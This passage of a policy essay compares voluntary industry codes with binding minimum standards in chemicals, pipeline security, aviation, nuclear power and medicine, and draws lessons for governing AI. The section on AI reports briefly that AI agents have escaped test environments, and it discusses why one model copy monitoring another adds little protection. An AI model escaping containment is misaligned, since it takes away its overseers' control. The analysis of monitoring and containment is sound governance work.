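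Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mostly made chemicals were more likely to belong to the programme. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies whose plants polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to belong.

One explanation is adverse selection, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists among the challenges facing industry codes. If any company can join a code, it attracts the companies that most need its label. Suppose membership costs a company $1 million a year in fees and paperwork. A dirty company saves $3 million by joining, because the label deters lawsuits and protests, while a clean company saves only $500,000, because it faced few of either anyway. Only the dirty company joins.

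Now suppose that the code sets an emissions limit and an inspector enforces it. The clean company already meets the limit, but the dirty one would have to spend another $4 million to do so, bringing its total cost of membership to $5 million. The dirty company joins and cleans up only if the label is worth more than that to it. The clean company joins if the label, which is now evidence of low emissions, is worth more than $1 million to it.

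Without the limit, the worst company benefits most from the label. This is worse than the situation in premise 3, where a company gets credit regardless of how much care is behind its announcement. The worst company benefits this way only if outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", but they did not measure how much credit members received.

King and Lenox's data also don't show that the label attracted dirty companies. The association was founded in 1872, and many of its members in 1990 had presumably joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. Among companies that joined or left after 1990, they found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or clean ones leaving. It is safer to conclude that the code did not keep dirty companies out.

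### Whether members cut pollution faster

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In some of their comparisons members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that changed their membership. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

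The industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but only because non-members sped up. Members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved, because the programme helped to clean up both groups.

Companies also chose whether to join, which can bias a simple comparison of members with non-members. The comparison makes the code look worse than it was if members found it unusually hard to cut pollution, and better if they would have cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using the fact that a company normally joins with all its plants.

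Researchers can use circumstances at a company's other plants to separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from the reasons for joining. Suppose that regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more reason to join, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana joins too, even though the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on that plant. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption, but it is a strong one.

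One version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that, on average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several of its analyses, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants. The version published in 2013 used a larger sample and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. Neither version found an average benefit, though the size of the effect evidently depends on the method and sample.

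In the raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among the programme's members between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6 percent a year among non-members. The unfavourable finding about the programme therefore depends on the statistical adjustments. Some adjustment is necessary because members were larger and dirtier to begin with, but it makes the finding less certain than a direct count would be.

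Both studies also rely on emissions that plants reported themselves. If members measured their emissions more carefully than other companies, they would look dirtier than they were. Because plants don't publish how much they produce, the researchers used the number of employees as a substitute.

Members and non-members were subject to the same environmental laws, so the studies test whether a code with no stated level of performance and no outside checks adds anything to the law. For pollution, it seems to have added little or nothing. The studies do not test whether a minimum standard would have done better.

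The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme improved members' safety. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Doing less to control emissions is cheaper for the company, as premise 4 requires, but doing less to prevent explosions may not be. A voluntary code may work better where companies already have a reason to be careful and mainly lack knowledge.

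### Adding an outside auditor

By 2002 the association, renamed the American Chemistry Council, was changing the programme. In reply to the criticism, it told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care members had to be certified by a third party, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019).

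This change allows premise 2 to be examined separately, because the same programme ran first without outside assessment and then with it. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same period. The difference between the two changes was not statistically significant for either the likelihood or the severity of accidents.

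Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Members may also have had less room to improve if the programme had already made them safer. But the result is what we would expect if auditors checked that a company had a management system without requiring any particular level of safety. The external auditors in the White House Accord could have the same limitation.

King argues in a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need impartial checks and an outside power to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. King and Lenox earlier made a similar point about the nuclear industry, where a federal regulator backed up the companies' own inspections.

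### Voluntary guidelines for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of more than 2.7 million miles of American pipelines. A 2007 law directed it to issue security regulations if it considered them appropriate, but it relied on voluntary guidelines instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security* reports that the industry argued that regulations were unnecessary because operators had already voluntarily adopted effective security programmes. Companies were using their voluntary efforts as an argument against a binding rule, which is a form of the credit in premise 3.

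The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the arrangement in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). The guidelines asked each operator to identify its own critical facilities, which TSA would consider for inspection. They gave eight criteria but did not define important terms. One criterion was whether damage to a facility could "cause mass casualties or significant health effects". An operator told the auditors that this wording could mean a specific number of people or enough patients to overwhelm the local health department, a number that would vary from place to place.

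Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems reported that they had no critical facilities, so TSA would not inspect any of their sites. Three of the ten operators GAO interviewed said some companies might be taking advantage of the criteria's unclear wording. Another operator wrote its own, clearer criteria and found two more critical facilities.

TSA officials replied that operators were in the best position to judge. They said the companies reporting no critical facilities had enough spare capacity to keep operating if they lost a facility, and that TSA had questioned these companies closely. That may be true of some of the 34, but several of the criteria concern harm to the public, such as mass casualties, and spare capacity elsewhere in the pipeline doesn't prevent an explosion from killing people nearby.

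This is better evidence for premise 1 than the chemical studies, because it identifies the vague words and a decision that depended on them. It doesn't prove that any operator chose a lenient reading to avoid inspection. All ten operators interviewed said they had implemented the parts of the guidelines they considered applicable, and five called the guidelines generally or somewhat effective.

Outside assessment was also weak. TSA's pipeline security branch had 14 staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 onwards. In 2014 it carried out no reviews of operators' corporate security, although it would have needed 46 to cover the top 100 systems. With help from contractors, it had completed 23 reviews in fiscal year 2018 by July. But the reviews were voluntary, and for five years TSA had not tracked whether operators acted on its recommendations. Six of the ten operators doubted that TSA's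 staff and contractors knew enough about cybersecurity to assess it fully.

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. But it objected to the phrase "significant weaknesses", calling it "an unfortunate mischaracterization" of the programme, as E&E News reported in *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

### The Colonial attack and the binding directives

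In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of pipeline supplying fuel to the East Coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the Transportation Security Administration then used its existing emergency powers to issue two directives to critical pipeline operators. The directives required operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and adopt specific defences.

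TSA already had the legal power to issue a binding cybersecurity rule, so the lack of one before the attack was a choice. It used that power only after the shutdown. One successful attack doesn't show that the voluntary guidelines had failed everywhere, or that a binding rule would have stopped this one. TSA also had not tracked which operators adopted the guidelines, so it couldn't compare those that followed them with those that didn't.

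Operators soon complained that the directives were too prescriptive, the usual objection to detailed rules, and TSA moved to a "results-based approach" in response to industry feedback, as PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* reports. A hypothetical rule that every computer must install security updates within ten days might suit an office but not the equipment controlling a pump, which an operator may be unable to restart without stopping the fuel. A rule based on outcomes could instead require that the pumps keep running safely if hackers get into the office network, and let the operator decide how to separate the pumps from that network.

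Operators still have duties under the revised approach. A later version requires them to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year, according to SecurityWeek. They can meet the required outcomes through their own implementation plans and draw on industry standards they already use. Jason Christopher of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, praised this flexibility.

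The revision is relevant to the worry that an early rule will lock in ineffective measures. TSA issued rules before it knew the best way to write them, then revised them after hearing from the companies that had to follow them, and kept them mandatory. It could do this quickly because directives don't have to go through the normal public comment process. A statute or an ordinary regulation would have been harder to correct. There is less evidence on whether the directives made pipelines safer, because successful attacks are uncommon and a year without one may only mean that nobody tried.

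In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent regulation, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, for pipelines, railways and some bus companies. It would cover about 115 pipeline systems and facilities. Each operator would need a TSA-approved cybersecurity programme, a yearly evaluation and independent assessors, and would have to report incidents within 24 hours. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years for all the industries covered. Scott Gorton, TSA's head of surface transport policy, said the agency was open to letting each operator explain how it would protect its own systems, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA aims for harmonization in proposed surface transportation cyber rule* (2025).

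Companies would propose much of their own protection and an official would judge whether it was enough, as under the EU's code for AI. TSA would need far more capacity than it had in 2014 to reject weak plans.

TSA had not finalised the regulation by June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year, and the pipeline rule isn't one of them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule. For now, pipeline operators' cybersecurity duties come mainly from the emergency directives, which TSA has repeatedly revised and extended, according to GAO.

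## Aviation: a legal minimum with advisory material under it

Congress let the TSA decide whether pipelines needed binding security rules, but it gave the FAA less choice over aviation. The U.S. Code's *General requirements*, which dates back to a 1958 act, directs the head of the FAA to promote safe flight by prescribing "minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. When writing these standards, the FAA must consider airlines' duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". The law therefore treats the minimum as a starting point rather than the goal. The FAA can exempt a company from a requirement only if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest.

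### The rule, the circular and the certificate

The FAA carries out this duty through binding rules. Rule 25.1309, for example, covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, such as the flight controls and the electrical supply. It requires any catastrophic failure of these systems, normally one that destroys the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", but it does not give a numerical probability.

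The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The circular sets out accepted ways to comply with the rule. A manufacturer may use other methods, but the rule still applies. A new design also needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues under another section of the U.S. Code when it finds that the design meets the minimum standards.

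Suppose a manufacturer wants to rely on experience instead of the circular's methods. Its flight control computer has flown for 50 million hours on an older aircraft without a catastrophic failure. The FAA will consider this argument, but by the rule of thumb from the canning example (three divided by the number of trials), the record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 60 per billion hours. The manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to establish a rate of one per billion this way. The FAA could accept the record as useful evidence and still ask for more, because the manufacturer may choose its method but must still meet the required level of safety.

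Following the circular doesn't guarantee approval either. A design that meets the circular's numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and the FAA can ask for more if it learns that the circular's method would not satisfy the rule in a particular case. The EU's code for AI has a similar status, though the law it accompanies leaves companies to propose the acceptable level of risk. NHTSA's advice on automated driving was not tied to any rule.

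Governments have a similar arrangement with each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts both Standards and Recommended Practices. A country must either follow a Standard or notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. Following a Recommended Practice is desirable but not required, and ICAO only invites countries to report differences from it. The two can cover the same subject. At large airports, for example, the Standard is a safety area extending at least 90 metres beyond the strip around a runway, in case an aircraft overruns, and the Recommended Practice is 240 metres.

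ICAO cannot fine a country that falls short of the Standards, but other governments can refuse to recognise its certificates if its requirements are less strict, and can bar airlines they don't trust. The EU barred the Indonesian carrier Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX. Countries' duty to notify differences from the Standards lets other governments see where their practices are weaker. AI developers have no equivalent duty, since there is no common standard from which they could declare a difference.

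### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that such faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking this by adding up the probability of every hazard proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

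10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figure ever since. It also allows less serious failures to happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
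| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulators assumed there were a hundred such failures rather than counting them. An aircraft with 500, each exactly at the limit, would have five times as many accidents from system faults as the regulators allowed for. Even a hundred could be too many for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet accumulates 75 million hours. Any one failure at the limit then has about a 7 percent chance of happening in that time, which fits the circular's definition of "extremely improbable" as not expected in the life of the whole fleet. But a hundred such failures would together cause seven or eight accidents.

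The FAA says the figures are not its goals for the accident rate. They began as a rough estimate and a convenient assumption, and the FAA keeps them because aircraft designed using them and other precautions have proved acceptably safe over decades of service.

Another precaution is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the previous version of the circular, told manufacturers to assume that any one component could fail during a flight. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can keep it flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, a tenth of the permitted rate. But if one failure in every thousand comes from a shared power supply and disables both, the aircraft will lose both about once in 100 million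 hours, ten times the permitted rate. Manufacturers therefore have to look for common causes as well as multiply probabilities.

Software is harder to treat this way because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the software standard DO-178 as proof that verifiable numerical limits are possible for very complex systems, and reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under it. But the circular lists DO-178 among methods for systems too complex to test exhaustively. These methods control how engineers write requirements, check them and verify the design, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Aviation sets a numerical limit on system failures but relies largely on process requirements for the software inside those systems.

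### What AI lacks

The British regulators began with counts of accidents and flight hours. Nobody has a comparable accident rate for AI catastrophes, and it isn't clear what would replace the flight hour. The number of requests would be a poor substitute, because a request for help with a biological weapon carries far more risk than a request for a recipe.

Engineers can also learn how often a pump fails by watching other pumps. A pump doesn't find a way around its safety valve, but AI agents have already found ways out of their test environments. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another and each makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, both will fail together once in a million cases only if their mistakes are independent. Two copies with the same training may make the same mistakes, in which case the monitor adds almost no protection.

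Aviation regulators face these problems too when AI is used in aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust a system using data, and aviation standards, which require documents and approvals at each stage. A review it cites concluded that no single certification method was sufficient for machine learning at every level of criticality. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the aviation certification community has acknowledged that its existing frameworks do not work for AI systems.

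*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that aviation's requirements for documents could still be applied to AI. For example, a governance document would have to define success and state its scope, and regulators could set a minimum completeness score based on the risk. This would rule out some of the vaguest company frameworks, but a complete document can still set a lenient limit.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators approve frontier AI much as the FAA approves aircraft. For each product, regulators would list the conditions that together made it safe enough to release, and the developer would have to meet every one with overwhelming confidence. Each condition would need a test that seldom missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Such tests are scarce. For example, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge could not establish whether the risk from its models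 was high or low. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also warns that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

The ban on single points of failure may be easier to borrow, because it doesn't depend on accident statistics. Uber's test cars would have violated it, since only one operator's attention could keep a software error from causing a fatal crash. A similar rule for AI agents could require that an agent stay contained in its test environment even if any one safeguard fails. Officials would still have to check that the safeguards didn't share a weakness.

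### Voluntary programmes above the minimum

Airlines and pilots also do a good deal more than the minimum standards require. Since April 1976, pilots have been able to report incidents and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. According to Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two*, the system has received more than 1.5 million reports, and a pilot who reports accidentally breaking a rule usually escapes FAA enforcement action.

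If three pilots from different airlines each descend too early at the same airport, for instance, their reports may reveal a confusing chart. Punishing the first pilot would not fix the chart and might discourage the other two from reporting. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, adds that people must also believe their reports will bring a meaningful response.

Airlines also share data through ASIAS, a programme launched in October 2007 that combines information from many sources to monitor known risks and find new ones. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a participant saying that ASIAS gives a general view of how a system operates and does not compare airlines or crews. That probably makes airlines more willing to contribute. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of government and industry, uses ASIAS findings to develop safety improvements that airlines adopt voluntarily.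 *Future IASMS Perspective for Commercial Air Carriers* (2022) describes how some airlines also invite trained observers, typically their own pilots, to ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record errors. A 2026 working paper for ICAO describes voluntary reporting as a core element of the national safety programmes that ICAO expects governments to run.

These programmes work alongside binding rules. A pilot's report to NASA doesn't affect whether the aircraft needs a certificate, and the promise of leniency is valuable only because the FAA could otherwise act. NHTSA tried to learn from this model. In *Big Brother vs. Safety*, Millam (2016) recalls a meeting where NHTSA's head brought airlines and carmakers together to discuss aviation's experience. Four years later, NHTSA's voluntary scheme for sharing information about automated driving produced reports that the NTSB considered generally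 useless. Airlines had certified aircraft, decades of shared accident investigations and a shared understanding of what counted as a safety problem, whereas developers of automated cars had little of this.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The American nuclear industry has gone further than the airlines. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for its own plants and inspect them. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues. Utilities lend it many of its technical staff and were due to send about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

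Teams visit each plant about every two years. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with standards that often exceed federal rules, and grade it from 1 to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can go to the utility's board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules. It keeps the grades confidential, but a bad one can still cost a utility money, because members have authorised INPO to give its evaluations to their mutual insurer, which uses them in setting premiums (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

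This arrangement is much stronger than the early version of Responsible Care, in which chemical companies graded themselves and none was ever expelled. In a presentation on why INPO works, Ellis lists five factors: the involvement of chief executives, a focus only on nuclear safety, support from the industry, accountability, and independence from both members and the regulator. Ellis includes numerical grades, pressure from other utilities, and insurance rates under accountability.

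The nuclear industry also has an unusual incentive to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Safer plants are often more profitable too. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies also share a reputation. But AI companies compete to release better models, and one that expects to win may care less about the industry's reputation than a utility does.

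INPO's effect is hard to measure. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also regulates them all. Plants have become much more reliable, but new technology and federal inspections could explain part of that. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, gives INPO much of the credit, and told Camacho that its reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

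In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can reduce risks from frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise. They address recommendations to national regulators as well as to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The nuclear case suggests why regulators matter, because INPO can concentrate on excellence only while the NRC enforces the minimum. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

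That division of labour is now under some strain. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans to reduce federal inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join, and one said it was too early to commit fully. If the NRC relies on INPO's work when deciding how much to inspect, companies outside INPO could get less scrutiny from both.

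### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was subject to binding rules, a stated level of safety and official approval, all of which voluntary AI guidance lacks. The FAA approved the model in March 2017, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, a new software feature that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. According to the House committee's report, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft the day before the first crash. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and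 the aircraft reached Jakarta. It crashed the following day, when the crew had no extra pilot to help them.

The principle that no single fault should cause a catastrophe was meant to prevent this kind of accident. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS, so it did not classify this failure as catastrophic, and the strictest requirements did not apply. The FAA's table set a limit for each level of severity, but Boeing's assumption about pilots determined which limit MCAS had to meet.

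Boeing had evidence against that assumption. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, as Business Jet Traveler notes in its account of the committee's findings. Boeing was not required to share the result with the FAA or its customers, and it didn't. The committee called this "inconceivable and inexcusable".

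Boeing's own employees did much of the checking that might have led an FAA engineer to challenge the assumption. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to judge compliance on its behalf, partly because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. These employees represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays them, and the committee found "inherent conflicts of interest". In 2016 one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. The committee found several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer.

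The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews.

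Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed repair. The committee was partly right, since Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result. But the legal minimum may have been strict enough, and the assessment at fault. If an independent engineer had known how long pilots might take to respond, a false activation could have been classified as catastrophic, and a design that depended on one sensor would then have failed to meet the minimum. An AI law that set a strict limit but let developers classify their own risks, or choose who checked them, would have the same weakness.

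### Reforms since the crashes

Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer chooses for this work, prohibited managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information.

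In August 2024 the FAA revised Rule 25.1309 and the circular. The rule now states that a single fault must not cause a catastrophic failure, a principle that previously appeared in the circular. The change was part of a broader effort to align American and European requirements. As the 2020 Act instructed, the new circular also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. If a design depends on the crew's reaction, the manufacturer should verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and may need to run simulator tests in complex cases.

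The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. Officials therefore have to judge whether an assumption about pilots is reasonable, and they may disagree. Another law, passed in May 2024, requires the FAA to audit how consistently its staff apply guidance "from person to person and office to office".

Delegation remains difficult to get right. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and began issuing them itself. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA then limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA.

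## Medicine: legal minimums and what they do to practice

Medicine allows better comparisons than aviation, where every airliner sold in the United States has to meet the FAA's minimum standards, so there are no exempt airliners to compare with the rest. Some states introduced staffing minimums for nursing homes when others did not. In the 1960s, experts reviewed thousands of drugs that companies had started selling before they had to prove the drugs worked.

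### Proof that a drug works

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. A year later Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and companies usually didn't have to show that their drugs worked.

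In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, refused to approve it because the company had supplied too little evidence of safety. By the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. Although the safety requirement had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, Merrell had distributed it through doctors to nearly 20,000 patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency identified 17 affected births in the United States.

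Congress strengthened the law in October 1962. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes. A company now had to prove that its drug was effective, using adequate and well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts. The FDA had to approve the drug before it went on sale, so a company could no longer sell it just because the agency had not objected. Companies also had to report serious side effects once a drug was on sale.

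The law did not specify how much evidence was enough, but for decades the FDA generally asked for two successful trials. By the usual statistical convention, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to show a benefit, so the chance of two such trials both seeming to show one is about one in 1,600. This protection depends on the FDA seeing every trial. If a company ran 20 trials of a useless drug and submitted only the best two, both would seem successful about 9 percent of the time.

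The FDA also publishes guidance documents. Like the FAA's circulars, these interpret binding rules but are not binding. In June 2020, for example, the agency told developers that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent at least half of cases in a trial.

The 1962 law also ordered a review of the drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, 30 panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found that only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. After more trials, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

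These companies had been free to test whether their drugs worked, and had some commercial reason to, since doctors prefer drugs that work. Many evidently did not test well enough. This supports the argument that firms do less when the law sets no minimum. But a drug was classed as "ineffective" if it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, so a few may have worked. The review also has no comparable count for drugs approved after 1962, so it doesn't measure how much the law improved them. Critics argued for two decades that the law delayed access to useful medicines.

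The FDA found it much easier to apply the minimum to new drugs than to remove old ones. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on a group of hormone tablets, almost 60 years after the review began. A few cases are still open, and those drugs may stay on sale until the FDA decides.

### Laboratories and hospitals

Other medical minimums apply to the organisations that provide care. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers in Pap tests, in which a technician examines cells under a microscope. Some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them read far more than they could examine carefully. Women died after technicians overlooked signs of cancer.

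Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which require almost every laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes to hold a federal certificate. Under the regulations, a technician may examine no more than 100 Pap slides a day, which is just under five minutes per slide over eight hours. The laboratory must also recheck at least a tenth of the slides it judged normal.

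For many other tests, an outside organisation checks the laboratory by sending it samples for which the organisation already knows the correct results. It normally sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory has to get at least four of the five right. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to perform that test. This is a performance requirement with an independent check, but the check is not very sensitive. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong would pass a round about 92 percent of the time, and one that gets four in ten wrong would still pass about a third of the time. A laboratory might also take more care with these samples than with patients' samples, although the rules forbid it.

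Hospitals must meet federal conditions before Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, will pay them. Many of these conditions are process requirements, such as staff training. On 5 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed removing several of them, including training on emergency readiness, patient transfers and obstetric care. National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* reports that CMS expects its whole package of changes, which also covers other kinds of provider, to save $320 million and 3.26 million hours of staff time. The expected savings don't show that the training was useless, but a training session is easier to dismiss as paperwork than a test in which a laboratory has to get four samples out of five right.

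Clinical guidelines, by contrast, advise doctors on treatment. A guideline may recommend bringing blood pressure below 130/80, but a doctor can accept a higher reading in a frail patient who faints on stronger medicine. Although the number is precise, it is a target for typical patients, not a minimum every doctor must meet. A court may still use a guideline as evidence of the standard of care.

### Whether firms sink to the minimum

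The main objection to a minimum standard is that firms above it will do less once they know how little the law requires. NursingHome411, a group that campaigns for nursing home residents, made this objection to a federal staffing rule in 2024. Its *Federal Staffing Standard* warned that the rule could be disastrous for residents of most homes, because those homes already had more staff than the rule would require.

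Federal law has long required nursing homes to have "sufficient" nursing staff without specifying total hours. Many states have set their own minimums, usually in hours of nursing care per resident per day. For instance, a home with 100 residents and 320 hours of nursing work a day provides 3.2 hours per resident.

Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied California and Ohio, which both raised their minimums around 2000. California's rose from 2.7 to 3.2 hours. The study followed individual homes over time, compared them with homes in states that had not changed their rules, and grouped them by their earlier staffing levels. Total nursing hours rose by 5 percent on average. The least-staffed quarter of homes added registered nurses and aides, while the best-staffed quarter cut aides' hours.

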